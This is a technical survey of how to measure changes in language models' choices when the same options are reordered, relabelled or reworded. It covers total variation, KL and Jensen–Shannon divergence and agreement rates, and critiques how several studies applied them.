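# Measuring how much a language model's choices change when the same options are presented differently

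## What counts as the same options in a different presentation

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to the probabilities it computes for what could come next. Researchers often ask such models to choose between two tasks, two moral actions or two sums of money. They treat the choices as evidence of what a model prefers or values, and some companies let software act on the choices directly. But a model may choose differently when only the order of the options, their labels or the wording around them changes. Several measures quantify this instability, and all of them require first deciding which prompts offer the same options.

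A prompt offers a model two tasks, summarising a lease for a property agent and checking the load calculation for a small bridge. The model must name one and then do it. When the lease is listed first as "Task A", the model answers "A" and starts on the lease. When the experimenter swaps the two tasks, so that the bridge is "Task A", the model still answers "A", but it has now chosen the bridge task and starts on that instead.

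The two tasks are fictional, but the format comes from *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026). That study gave 20 models pairs of occupational tasks, randomised which task stood in position A, and had each model begin the task it picked. Real reversals of this kind are easy to find. In *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, and answered "A" in both orders.

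### Items, presentations and draws

An *item* is one question and its fixed set of options, here the choice between the lease and the bridge. A *presentation* is one way of showing an item. Presentations can differ in the order of the options, their labels, the wording or the template, but the options themselves stay the same. A *draw* is one answer sampled from the model for one presentation. The lease-and-bridge example has one item and two presentations, with one draw from each.

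Two draws are weak evidence, since the model might have picked the bridge half the time in either order. The quantity to measure is the *choice distribution*, the probability the model gives each option under one presentation. With two options, the probability of X is enough, since Y gets the rest. A *presentation effect* is a difference between the choice distributions of two presentations of the same item.

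These probabilities are for the options, not the letters, so each letter the model answers with must be matched to the option it stood for. A script that logs only "A" or "B" would make the model in the example look perfectly steady. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) audited twelve models for demographic bias and matched each answer to the option's text rather than its position.

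There are two ways to get at a choice distribution. If the answer is a single letter and the experimenter can see the model's token probabilities (a token is a word or a fragment of one), it is enough to read off the probability of "A" and of "B" and rescale the pair so that they sum to one. Longer answers need a more general definition. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, define the probability of an option *a*, given a question *x*, as a sum over every token sequence *s* that expresses a choice of *a*:

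p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), for all s that mean "a"

"A", "Action 1" and "I would stop for the pedestrian" may all express the same option, and the probability that a model chooses that option is the sum of the probabilities of all such answers. Researchers can't compute this sum directly, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length and many vendors do not reveal token probabilities. Scherrer and colleagues therefore estimated it by sampling. For each presentation, they drew ten answers for ambiguous moral scenarios and five for clear ones, mapped each answer to an option by fixed rules, and used each option's share of the answers as its estimated probability.

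The two routes can give different results. Mozo Quesada and colleagues note from earlier work that the probabilities of the first token can differ from the answer the model goes on to write. Sampling also requires a rule for handling refusals. Scherrer and colleagues dropped invalid answers and entered 0.5 when a presentation yielded no valid answer. This convention is defensible, but it makes a model that won't answer indistinguishable from one that has no leaning.

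*Temperature* is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into sampling. For a one-token choice between two options, where X has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

p^(1/T) / [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

Temperature 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures increase the differences between them, so an option with probability 0.55 at temperature 1 gets about 0.60 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the model always produces its most probable token, so the same option gets 1.00 and the answers no longer show how close the probabilities were. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, temperature affects every token of the reasoning. The formula then no longer describes the final choice, and its probabilities can only be estimated by repeated sampling.

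Results from studies that use different temperatures are not directly comparable. Wang and colleagues ran everything at temperature 1, while Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, used 0 for reproducibility. Mazeika and colleagues found that temperature hardly affected the average preference scores they fitted (correlations above 0.99). But those scores pool many comparisons, so the correlations can be high even if the distribution for any single item changes a lot.

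### Kinds of presentation change

Order is the simplest thing to vary. Two options can be ordered in two ways, three in six, and four in 24, so studies with longer lists usually test only some of the orders. Mozo Quesada and colleagues ran each of their three-option questions twice, swapping the first two options and leaving the third in place.

Labels are the names the model uses for the options. Mazeika and colleagues tried A/B, Red/Blue, Alpha/Beta and 1/2, among others. Zhao and colleagues had models rank the four answers to knowledge questions and replaced the letters with Arabic or Roman numerals. They found that a model's rankings can change even when its success rate stays stable. GPT-4o put the correct answer first in 83.7 percent of cases with letters, 83.1 percent with Arabic numerals and 84.6 percent with Roman numerals. Its full rankings varied slightly more, with a similarity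 of 92.5 percent to the lettered version. For the other models, the similarity was between 86 and 91 percent.

Wording covers changes such as replacing "Which option do you prefer?" with "Which of these choices would you select?", both from *Utility Engineering*, and trivial flaws such as odd capitals, extra spaces and typos. A template is the larger frame that holds the question and options. Scherrer and colleagues wrote three templates, in which the model gives a letter, writes out the chosen action, or directly compares the two actions. They used each template with both option orders, which gave six presentations per item. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, crossed four prompt variants with both orders, gave the options random identifiers, and sampled each combination repeatedly. Crossing takes more calls, but it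 lets the analyst see whether a shift came from the order or the wording, which is impossible when a single new prompt changes everything at once.

Response format is whether the model has to pick one option, rank them all, or score each. A model should rank first the option it would pick, but for four of the five models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the top-ranked option was correct about five percentage points less often than the single pick. For the fifth, GPT-4o, the top-ranked option was correct more often, at 83.7 percent compared with 78.1 percent for the single pick.

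### The invariance principle

The standard reason for counting such changes as a defect comes from decision theory. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, hold that a rational preference between options should not reverse when only the frame changes. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, call this the invariance criterion of rational choice. In their best-known problem, a disease threatens 600 people, and respondents choose between a programme that saves 200 for certain and one that saves all 600 with probability one third and nobody with probability two thirds. About three quarters choose the certain programme. When the same programmes are described as 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody dies, a similar majority chooses the gamble.

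In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people obey invariance when it is clear that it applies, and often violate it otherwise. They therefore called the principle "normatively essential but descriptively invalid". Tests on language models almost never make it clear that invariance applies. Scherrer and colleagues, for instance, cleared the model's context before each question, so no model could compare two versions of an item.

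Tversky and Kahneman wrote about preferences that reverse. Because a language model has a probability of choosing each option, we can apply a stricter standard, which requires those probabilities to be the same under every presentation. A model that picks X with probability 0.95 in one order and 0.70 in the other fails this standard, even though X is its usual choice in both orders. Much of the disagreement between measures of instability arises because some count only reversals and others count any change in probability.

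Invariance applies only to equivalent descriptions, but the principle does not specify which descriptions are equivalent, so someone has to judge. Equivalence can be disputed even in the disease problem. A reader who takes "200 people will be saved" to mean *at least* 200 faces a different choice from one who reads "400 people will die" as an exact count. Even reordering can change the options, since "none of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list.

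Labels can carry meaning too. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sun and colleagues labelled identical scoring rubrics "no" and "yes" instead of 0 and 1, and 70.4% of one open-weight model's answers flipped. This could be called a gross failure of invariance, or the change could be said to alter the options themselves, since "yes" is not a neutral name for a rubric. Similarly, *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) raises the possibility that "Which item would you select first?" favours alphabetically earlier items, while "Which item do you prefer?" does not. The first question suggests a sequence to a human reader, so an analyst could reasonably treat the two as different questions.

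The more of the prompt a change alters, the harder it is to judge whether the options are still the same. *BiAxisBias* (2026) tested the same 200 propositions about social bias with four benchmark procedures that used different answer formats, and 9 of 28 pairs of models swapped rank at least once. Reviewers checked 200 of the converted items by hand and flagged 17 as critical. Some of the apparent instability may therefore come from conversions that altered the question.

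After settling on a set of equivalent presentations, the analyst must also decide how much weight to give each one in an average. Scherrer and colleagues say the analyst is responsible for this decision because nobody knows how often users phrase a question in each way, and they note that different weights can lead to different conclusions. They gave all their templates equal weight. Most studies also choose equal weights, which is a sensible default.

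### Repeats, menus and facts

Repeating a prompt unchanged does not change the presentation, so any variation in the answers is *choice randomness*. At temperature 1, sampling causes some of this variation. A little can remain even at temperature 0, because other requests in the same processing batch may slightly alter the computed numbers. Mozo Quesada and colleagues re-ran ten model configurations with different shuffles and a different batch size to bound this remaining variation.

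Repeating identical requests as well as reordering the options helps show how much of the change in a model's choices is due to order. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) did both with Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice and a probability instead of text. When 493 pairwise requests were repeated unchanged, Jev picked the same winner 98.6 percent of the time. Reversing the order of the pair changed the winner in 8.8 percent of cases in one of the paper's studies and 8.5 percent in another.

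Adding or removing an option changes the item itself. In an example from PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, documentation for a software package that analyses choice data, GPT-4o-mini screened a job applicant. Offered "hold" and "phone screen", the model chose the phone screen. When "auto-reject" was added, it chose "hold", apparently because that was now the middle option. This breaks a different principle, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which Zhao and colleagues rightly test as a separate criterion. Terms in the literature can blur the distinction. *Inclusion-of-Thoughts* (Ghasemi Madani, Han and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses "preference instability" for what happens when extra plausible options draw a model away from the correct answer. Keeping menu changes separate also avoids a measurement problem. The distributions before and after a third option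 is added cover different sets of outcomes, and any probability the model gives the new option comes from the first two. A direct comparison therefore mixes the new option's share with any change in the balance between the old ones.

Finally, an experimenter may change the facts of the case. In the trolley problems in *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), diverting the trolley kills one person in one version and two in another. A model that diverts in the first and refuses in the second has responded to the additional death, and this should not count against it. Changing the sum in GPT-4o's choice between money and a car also changes the facts. When Mazeika and colleagues raised the sum to $10,000, the model took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car in both orders. Each sum is therefore a separate item with two presentations, and only the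 original sum shows a presentation effect.

### Four imaginary models

Real models are messy, so the four imaginary models below have exactly known probabilities. Each gets the same item, a choice between X and Y, in two presentations that differ only in the order of the options.

| Model | Probability of X when X is first | Probability of X when X is second |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0.50 | 0.50 |
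| Position follower | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Leaning | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Near-tied | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The indifferent model picks each option half the time, whatever the order, so its answers vary but show no presentation effect. The position follower picks the first option regardless of content, as GPT-4o did with the $3,000 and the car. The leaning model usually picks X, and more often when X is first. The near-tied model gives a probability of 0.55 to whichever option comes first, so a small position effect is enough to change which option it favors.

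Models probably often change their choice between presentations when the options are nearly tied. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that position effects were concentrated in choices between two options close in utility. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) found a similar pattern with lists of 20 options. When shuffling the list changed the answer, at least one of the two answers was among the model's three highest-ranked options over 90 percent of the time.

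The figures in the table are probabilities at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the leaning model would choose X every time in both orders, so its answers would show no presentation effect. The near-tied model would choose whichever option came first, as the position follower does. An experimenter who saw only answers at temperature 0 could not tell a model with a five-point presentation effect from one that always chooses the first option.

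## Divergence between choice distributions

A divergence measure expresses how far apart two choice distributions are as a single number, which is zero if they are identical. Studies of language models mostly use total variation distance, Kullback–Leibler divergence or Jensen–Shannon divergence. These measures can rank the same models differently because they assign different scores to the same shift in probability.

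### Total variation distance

For choice distributions P and Q over the same options, the total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|, over all options a

The sum is halved because it counts every shift twice, once where an option loses probability and once where another gains it. With two options, the distance is the difference in the probability of X. The leaning model, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.70, has a distance of 0.25. The distance is 0.10 for the near-tied model, 1 for the position follower and 0 for the indifferent model.

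With more options, the distance is also the largest change in the probability of any group of options. Suppose four options have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one order and 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2 in another. The distance is 0.2, which equals the fall in the combined probability of the first two options, from 0.7 to 0.5.

Total variation gives a move from 0.50 to 0.55 the same score as a move from 0.95 to 1.00. Analysts often want this, but if Y is an action the model should never take, the difference between choosing it one time in twenty and never choosing it may matter much more than a change of the same size near 0.50. Measures based on logarithms give more weight to changes near zero.

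### Kullback–Leibler divergence

When a model picks an option that had probability p, the choice carries −log2(p) bits of surprise. That is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and 4.3 bits for 0.05. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra surprise for someone who expects Q when the choices really follow P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) log2 [P(a) / Q(a)]

Imagine a user who has always listed X second and has learned that the leaning model picks it 70 percent of the time. The user now lists X first, and the model picks it 95 percent of the time. The extra surprise per choice is

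0.95 × log2(0.95/0.70) + 0.05 × log2(0.05/0.30) = 0.4185 − 0.1292 = 0.289 bits

Another user has always listed X first and expects the model to choose it 95 percent of the time. When this user moves X to second place, the divergence is 0.467 bits. It is higher because the model now chooses Y 30 percent of the time, and the user expected only 5 percent.

KL divergence depends on which distribution serves as the reference. This can be useful if one presentation is a natural baseline. Two orders of the same list have no natural baseline, so an analyst who reports only one direction has chosen it arbitrarily, and that choice changes the leaning model's score by more than half.

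A worse problem is that KL divergence is infinite if Q gives an option zero probability and P gives it some. This happens with the position follower in both directions. It also happens through sampling, because an estimate often contains zeros that the true distribution does not. In about 60 percent of sets of ten draws with X first, the leaning model never picks Y. Researchers usually add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, but its size affects the result.

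### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average, the pooled distribution M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The divergence is the same if P and Q are swapped. It is also always finite, because M gives every option at least half the probability that P or Q gives it, so no ratio in the formula can exceed 2.

Jensen–Shannon divergence can also be written as the entropy of the pooled distribution minus the average entropy of the separate ones, which is often easier to work with. The *entropy* of a distribution, H, is its average surprise, −Σ p log2 p. It is 0 when the choice is certain and 1 bit when the choice is split evenly between two options.

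For the leaning model, the pooled probability of X is 0.825, which has an entropy of 0.669 bits. The separate entropies are 0.286 bits with X first and 0.881 bits with X second, for an average of 0.584 bits. The divergence is the pooled entropy minus this average, or 0.085 bits. It is 0.007 bits for the near-tied model and 1 bit for the position follower.

| Model | Total variation | KL, X second as reference | KL, X first as reference | Jensen–Shannon | Average entropy |
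|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Position follower | 1.00 | infinite | infinite | 1.000 | 0 |
| Leaning | 0.25 | 0.289 | 0.467 | 0.085 | 0.584 |
| Near-tied | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

All columns except total variation are in bits. One bit equals 0.693 with natural logarithms and 0.301 with base-10 logarithms, so a divergence reported without its base is hard to interpret. Some software returns the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, called the Jensen–Shannon distance. For the leaning model, the distance would be 0.292 with base-2 logarithms, more than three times the divergence.

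### More than two presentations

A study with six prompts per item has fifteen pairs of prompts to compare. It could average over the pairs, but the entropy form extends directly to any number of presentations. If p_z is the choice distribution under presentation z, n is the number of presentations, and p̄ is the pooled distribution, then

JS = H(p̄) − (1/n) Σ H(p_z) = (1/n) Σ KL(p_z ‖ p̄)

This quantity is the *mutual information* between presentation and choice. Suppose an experimenter picks one of the presentations at random and the model gives one answer. An observer who doesn't know which presentation was shown can predict the answer only from the pooled distribution, with uncertainty H(p̄). If the observer learns the presentation, they can use p_z instead, and their uncertainty is then, on average, the mean of the separate entropies. Mutual information is the difference between these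 two uncertainties. The equality also holds when the presentations have unequal weights, provided the pooled distribution and the mean entropy use the same ones.

Mutual information is symmetric, so the divergence also measures how much a choice reveals about the presentation. If the position follower picks X, X must have been first. If the leaning model picks Y, the probability that X was second is 0.30/0.35, or 86 percent. But the leaning model rarely picks Y, and when it picks X, the probability that X was first is only 58 percent, so on average its choices reveal little about the order.

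The divergence is the amount of information that the choice and the presentation give about each other, so it can't exceed log2 of the number of options or log2 of the number of presentations, whichever is smaller. This ceiling is 1 bit for two options in six presentations, and also for 20 options in two orders. For four options in all 24 orders it is 2 bits, so a score of 1 bit is half the maximum there but the full maximum in the other two cases.

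The divergence cannot always reach its theoretical maximum. With two options and five paraphrases, the most even split for a model that is certain every time is three to two, which gives at most 0.971 bits. The divergence also depends on how many presentations disagree. A model that is certain in all six presentations of an item but reverses its choice in one scores 0.650 bits, nearly two thirds of its score for reversing in three.

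### Flat distributions

The divergence is 0.007 bits for the near-tied model, whose favourite option changes, and 0.085 bits for the leaning model, whose favourite stays the same. This follows from the formula. For two options, the pooled entropy is at most 1 bit, so the divergence is at most 1 minus the average entropy. Distributions that are close to even have an entropy close to 1 bit, so the divergence between them must be small even if the favourite changes.

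If a model gives X a probability of 0.6 in one order and 0.4 in the other, its usual choice reverses and the divergence is 0.029 bits. A model that moves from 1.0 to 0.8 has the same total variation distance of 0.2 and keeps the same usual choice, but its divergence is 0.108 bits, nearly four times as much. If a model never gives either option a probability above 0.6, its divergence between any two presentations cannot exceed 0.029 bits.

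The low divergence is correct, because someone who sees one answer from the 0.6/0.4 model learns very little about the order of the options. But a low divergence can come either from a model that strongly favors one option regardless of presentation or from one that barely favors either option. An analyst needs the average entropy to tell them apart.

Dividing the divergence by the largest value it could take, 1 minus the average entropy, overcorrects. The near-tied model's divergence equals its small maximum, so the model would score 1, the same as the position follower. A model that moves from 0.501 to 0.499 would also score 1. It is better to report the divergence and the average entropy side by side.

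### Consistency and entropy in moral judgments

Scherrer and colleagues introduced this pairing in their survey of moral choices. They gave 28 models 1,367 scenarios, 687 with a clearly better action and 680 without one, each in six question forms. Their *question-form consistency*, or QF-C, is 1 minus the many-presentation Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also report QF-E, the entropy of the choices under each form, averaged across the forms.

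A model's total uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its pooled distribution, is exactly QF-E plus (1 − QF-C). If the pooled answers split evenly, the answers may also split evenly under each form, or the model may always give the same answer under any one form but switch answers between forms.

In the survey's clear scenarios, six of the smallest models had unusually uncertain pooled answers, for two different reasons. OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 gave confident answers under each form, but the answers contradicted each other across forms. Scherrer and colleagues read the answers by hand and found that these models' answers depended on both the order of the actions and the template. They suspect that the training data contained fewer direct comparisons than lettered questions. The other three, Google's flan-t5-small and two small BLOOMZ models from BigScience,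 were uncertain under every form and passed the consistency test.

The study sorted the models using two thresholds, a QF-E of 0.7, which corresponds to roughly an 80/20 split, and a QF-C of 0.6. An 80/20 split has an entropy of 0.72 in bits and 0.50 in natural logarithms, so the units must be bits. Most models fell below the QF-E threshold and so counted as certain, but only some of these were consistent. The models were about as consistent on ambiguous scenarios as on clear ones. GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's text-bison-001 stood apart from the rest on the clear scenarios and remained fairly certain on the ambiguous ones. A group of open models was consistent but less certain.

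The thresholds guarantee that uncertain models pass the consistency test. A model with a QF-E above 0.7 can have a divergence of at most 0.3 bits, so its QF-C is at least 0.7. This leaves one of the four quadrants in the study's plot empty, however strongly a model reacts to the wording. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that an uncertain model responded to the meaning of the question.

The threshold for consistency is also lenient. A model that picks whichever action comes first 85 percent of the time, in every template and scenario, has an average entropy of 0.61 bits and a QF-C of 0.61. It counts as both certain and consistent under the study's thresholds, even though the content of the actions has no influence on its choices. The raw values of QF-C and QF-E are more informative than the classification, but they are estimated from only a few draws per form, and chance differences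 between such small samples increase the measured divergence.

### Pooling the forms to study context

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) reused the six question forms, this time to study how the circumstances of a dilemma change a model's judgment. They selected 302 of the ambiguous scenarios and wrote variations that spelled out the benefit of breaking a moral rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. Each of 22 models answered each version ten times under each form, giving 60 answers per version. Sauter and Schirmer pooled these into one probability that the model would break the rule. Their main measure is the change in this probability from the base scenario to the variation.

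This shift isn't a presentation effect, because the variations change the facts of the case and the pooling is meant to keep presentation effects out. With two actions, the size of the shift is the total variation distance between two pooled distributions. The study also keeps the shift's sign, which Jensen–Shannon divergence would discard. The sign matters here because nearly all the models moved toward breaking the rule, most by 5 to 15 percentage points.

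However, a pooled probability can hide position bias. A model that always picks the option in the same position has a pooled probability of 0.5 in the base scenario and in every variation, so its shift is zero, just like that of a model whose choices don't depend on the circumstances. Weaker position effects can also dilute the shift. If position decides half of a model's answers, a 20-point change in the other half shows up as a 10-point shift. Some of the differences in context sensitivity between models could therefore be differences in position bias, which the divergence between the six forms would help to reveal.

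This matters less for decisive models. If the pooled probability of breaking the rule is 0.05, the probability under any one of the six forms can't exceed 0.30, and the divergence between the forms can't exceed 0.29 bits. Sauter and Schirmer found that 19 of the 22 models usually favoured keeping the rule in the base scenarios, and that newer releases tended to favour it more strongly, with pooled probabilities of breaking it below 0.25. The pooled probabilities for the 2023 models were mostly near 0.5, which can occur either because half the forms lead the model to break the rule and half to keep it, or because the model's choices are evenly split under every form.

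### Paraphrases, base models and people

*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) mainly studies sensitivity to wording. The team collected more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, from euthanasia to Thanksgiving, and compared answers across paraphrases, languages, response formats and related questions on the same topic. GPT-4 wrote the paraphrases. The team checked 657 English ones on controversial topics and found that only three changed the meaning. Annotators for the Chinese, German and Japanese questions judged that only 69 percent of the sets they saw asked the same thing.

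Moore and colleagues' measure, D-D divergence, first finds the centroid of all the distributions, the one with the smallest average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the rest. The score is that average. QF-C, from Scherrer and colleagues, instead uses KL divergence from the plain average of the distributions. (Moore and colleagues describe it as a mean over pairs, but its definition compares each form with the pooled distribution.) The scales also differ. If a model completely reverses its answer in half of the presentations, the divergence behind QF-C is 1 bit, while Moore and colleagues give the maximum of D-D divergence as about 0.46.

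Of the usual conventions for Jensen–Shannon divergence, only the square root with natural logarithms reproduces both of the paper's ceilings, 0.46 for two possible answers and about 0.56 for three. In a complete reversal between two answers, half the distributions put all their probability on "supports" and half on "opposes", so the centroid is an even split. The divergence between the centroid and each distribution is 0.311 bits, or 0.216 with natural logarithms, and the square root of 0.216 is 0.46. The same calculation for three answers gives 0.318 with natural logarithms, and its square root is 0.564.

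It is fairly safe to infer that the scores are Jensen–Shannon distances, which are square roots of divergences, although the paper's formulas contain no square root. The appendix doesn't confirm this. It describes the score for two distributions as exactly half their ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence, which would make the maximum 0.50 in bits or 0.35 in natural logarithms. If the scores are distances, small differences look larger than they would as divergences. For example, a distance of 0.19 is 41 percent of the maximum distance, but the corresponding divergence is only 17 percent of the maximum divergence.

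The study found, surprisingly, that base models were generally more consistent than their fine-tuned versions. A base model has learned only to continue text, without the later fine-tuning that makes a chat assistant. On related questions about the same topic, the base version of Llama 3 had an average inconsistency of 0.12 and the chat version 0.19. The chat version's inconsistency also varied more by topic, from 0 to 0.45, compared with 0.07 to 0.20 for the base version.

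Flat distributions would produce this pattern. Suppose a model supports a topic with probability 0.77 on half of the questions and 0.23 on the other half. It reverses its usual answer as often as possible, and its score, computed as a square-root distance, is 0.20, which is the highest value the base version of Llama 3 reached on any topic. The base version's average of 0.12 would need probabilities of only 0.67 and 0.33. The chat version's score of 0.45 on its worst topic requires near-certain answers on both sides, while its score of 0 on other topics requires the same distribution on every question.

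A base model that strongly favored one answer, with only small shifts in probability, would also get a low score, so this doesn't prove that the base models' distributions were flat. But the finding can't count as evidence of steadier values until the average entropy of the two kinds of model is known, or until a measure that ignores confidence gives the same ranking. The comparison is also limited as evidence about presentation effects, because related questions are different items. Someone may consistently hold that euthanasia is moral but should be illegal. On paraphrases, where the options stay the same, Llama 3 was the exception, and its chat version was more consistent than its base version.

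Moore and colleagues also recruited 165 people as a baseline, 81 for paraphrases and 84 for related questions, and found that large models were at least as consistent as the people. On related questions, human inconsistency averaged 0.29. But the people could only answer yes or no, and the analysis treated each answer as a probability of 1 or 0, while the models' distributions came from their token probabilities.

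When divergence is computed from single answers instead of probabilities, choice randomness can look like a presentation effect. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 to each of five paraphrases. Its choice distributions are identical, so their divergence is 0. If a person with the same probabilities answers each paraphrase once, the most likely result is four yeses and one no. Treating those answers as probabilities of 1 and 0 gives a many-presentation Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.72 bits, where the maximum for five such answers is 0.97. This divergence comes entirely from choice randomness.

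The paper acknowledges that the binary answers probably overstate human inconsistency. As a check, it computes the entropy of the models' most probable answers, which makes their answers binary too, and the gap between people and models shrinks. A fairer test would ask people the same question several times, or score single answers sampled from the models. The claim that large models match human consistency rests on a comparison that favours the models.

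### KL divergence as a measure of depth

*Alignment Revisited* shows how easily a divergence can be misinterpreted. In the study, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 23 general questions of principle, such as whether pay should depend on contribution, each in eleven wordings. A model's stated preference was the share of its answers that endorsed the principle. The models then made choices in 124 concrete scenarios, and the revealed preference was the share of choices that fitted the principle. The study also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because, on average, it stayed neutral on 84 percent of the general questions. Many scenarios change the facts, so the gaps between stated and revealed preferences aren't purely presentation effects, but the divergence measures work the same way.

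The absolute gap between stated and revealed preferences was almost the same for the two models, 0.371 for GPT and 0.355 for Gemini. Their average KL divergences differed more, at 0.697 for GPT and 0.424 for Gemini. The paper concludes that GPT undergoes "deeper, more context-sensitive changes in its internal decision principles", while Gemini's changes are often superficial.

The calculation does not support this. Both measures use the same frequencies of the same visible answers, and neither contains information about what happens inside the model. If a model answers every question with one of the two options, its stated and revealed frequencies determine both numbers. For the same gap, KL divergence is higher when the stated preference is close to unanimous. By the paper's formula, a principle that falls from 100 to 60 percent support has a KL divergence of 0.907, while one that falls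 from 70 to 30 percent has a divergence of 0.146, although the gap is 40 points in both cases. The first divergence is higher because the answers to the general questions were more unanimous, so it does not show that the change was deeper.

The details in Appendix B make the difference between the models look even weaker. The logarithms are base 10, so the averages correspond to about 2.3 and 1.4 bits. To avoid dividing by zero, the calculation adds 0.001 to every stated frequency. If a model never endorses a principle in the general questions but always follows it in the scenarios, the result is log10(1/0.001), or 3.000. This is the measure's maximum, and it depends entirely on the added constant, so adding 0.0001 instead would have made it 4.000.

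GPT reached 3.000 on one question about reciprocity and 2.514 on one about risk, and these two questions account for most of its lead. Without them, its average drops to 0.501, compared with 0.440 for Gemini on the same remaining questions. The apparent contrast between the two kinds of model is therefore largely due to two questions and the choice of a constant.

One of Gemini's results is also impossible as a KL divergence. On the second risk question, the paper reports an absolute deviation of 0.312 and a KL divergence of 0.000. KL divergence in natural logarithms must be at least twice the square of the total variation distance (*Pinsker's inequality*). For a distance of 0.312, the minimum is 0.195, or 0.085 in base 10. The added constant is much too small to explain the difference. The KL divergence reported for a question about fairness is also too low. It is 0.022, but the deviation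 of 0.200 requires at least 0.035 even in base 10.

Neutral answers may be the cause, because the study counts them for neither principle, so the frequencies for the two principles need not sum to one. The formula then no longer compares two probability distributions, and its result can be zero or negative when the frequencies differ. A misprint is also possible. The absolute deviations are more reliable, and they show two models with about the same overall gap.

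### Top options and the tail

A single number can describe any change in a choice between two options, but with hundreds of options the same divergence may mean that a model has new favourites or that it has reshuffled options it rarely chooses. Suppose a list of 300 options is shown in two orders, and five of the options together hold half of the probability in each order. In one model, those five keep the same probabilities, but the other half of the probability moves to completely different options in the second order. In another model, the other 295 options keep the same probabilities, but the favourites' half goes entirely to one of the five in the first order and to a different one in the second. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two orders is 0.5 bits for both models.

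*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases by computing the divergence three times. One value covers the full distribution. The *mode divergence* compares only the five most probable options, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The *tail divergence* does the same for all the other options. In the example, the model with steady favourites has a mode divergence of 0 and a tail divergence of 1 bit, and the other model has the reverse.

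Their study asked models to write out a probability for each of 300 American airports as a traveller's destination. It repeated the same prompt up to 20 times, so it measured randomness in the models' choices. After the first five repeats, the favourite airports varied much less than the rest, with a mode divergence of about 0.06 and a tail divergence of about 0.13. The options outside the top five held 37 to 40 percent of the probability.

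Some of this difference is built into the method. Huang and colleagues point out that rescaling a small probability also rescales its noise, which turns minor fluctuations in the tail into larger relative ones. The two values also don't add up to the total divergence. The total can be split exactly if the analyst fixes the group of top options in advance. It then equals the divergence in the group's total probability, plus the divergences within the group and within the tail, each weighted by the probability it holds. The split is exact only if the averages within the group and within the tail give more weight to presentations that assign that part more probability.

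The same method applies to reordered lists. Huang and colleagues shuffled the 300 airports into 15 different orders, and Chicago O'Hare was among the five most probable destinations every time.

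## Agreement between choices

The agreement rate is the share of comparisons in which a model picks the same option in two presentations of an item. The *flip rate* is one minus this share. An agreement rate is easier to compute than a divergence because it requires only the model's choices, not the probabilities of the options. Papers call it consistency, stability or robustness, and they compute it in at least three ways, which can give different numbers for the same model.

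### Single draws, majorities and pairs

The simplest method takes one draw from each presentation and counts the items on which the draws match. For an item with choice distributions P and Q, the expected agreement rate is the probability that both draws give the same option:

A = Σ P(a) Q(a), over all options a

The leaning model picks X in both draws with probability 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665 and Y in both with probability 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015, so its agreement rate is 0.68. The rate is 0.50 for the indifferent model, 0.495 for the near-tied model and 0.00 for the position follower. The indifferent model flips half the time even though it has no presentation effect, because randomness in its choices also lowers this kind of agreement.

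With two options, if p and q are the probabilities of X in the two presentations, the formula becomes

A = ½ + ½ (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

The last term is negative only if X is the usual choice in one presentation and Y in the other. Randomness alone can lower the expected rate to one half but no further, so a lower rate means that the usual choice reverses on at least some items. For example, in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), nineteen models picked one of two sentences in a grammar test, with each pair shown in both orders. The average agreement rate was 0.242. For ten of the models it was below 0.05, because each of those ten almost always named the same letter in both orders, regardless of which sentence it stood for.

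A second method takes several draws from each presentation and compares the most frequent choices. The leaning model's majority choices agree because it usually chooses X in both orders, while those of the near-tied model and the position follower differ between orders. The indifferent model has no majority choice, so its agreement is undefined. In practice, an odd number of draws always produces a winner, and the indifferent model's winners match half the time.

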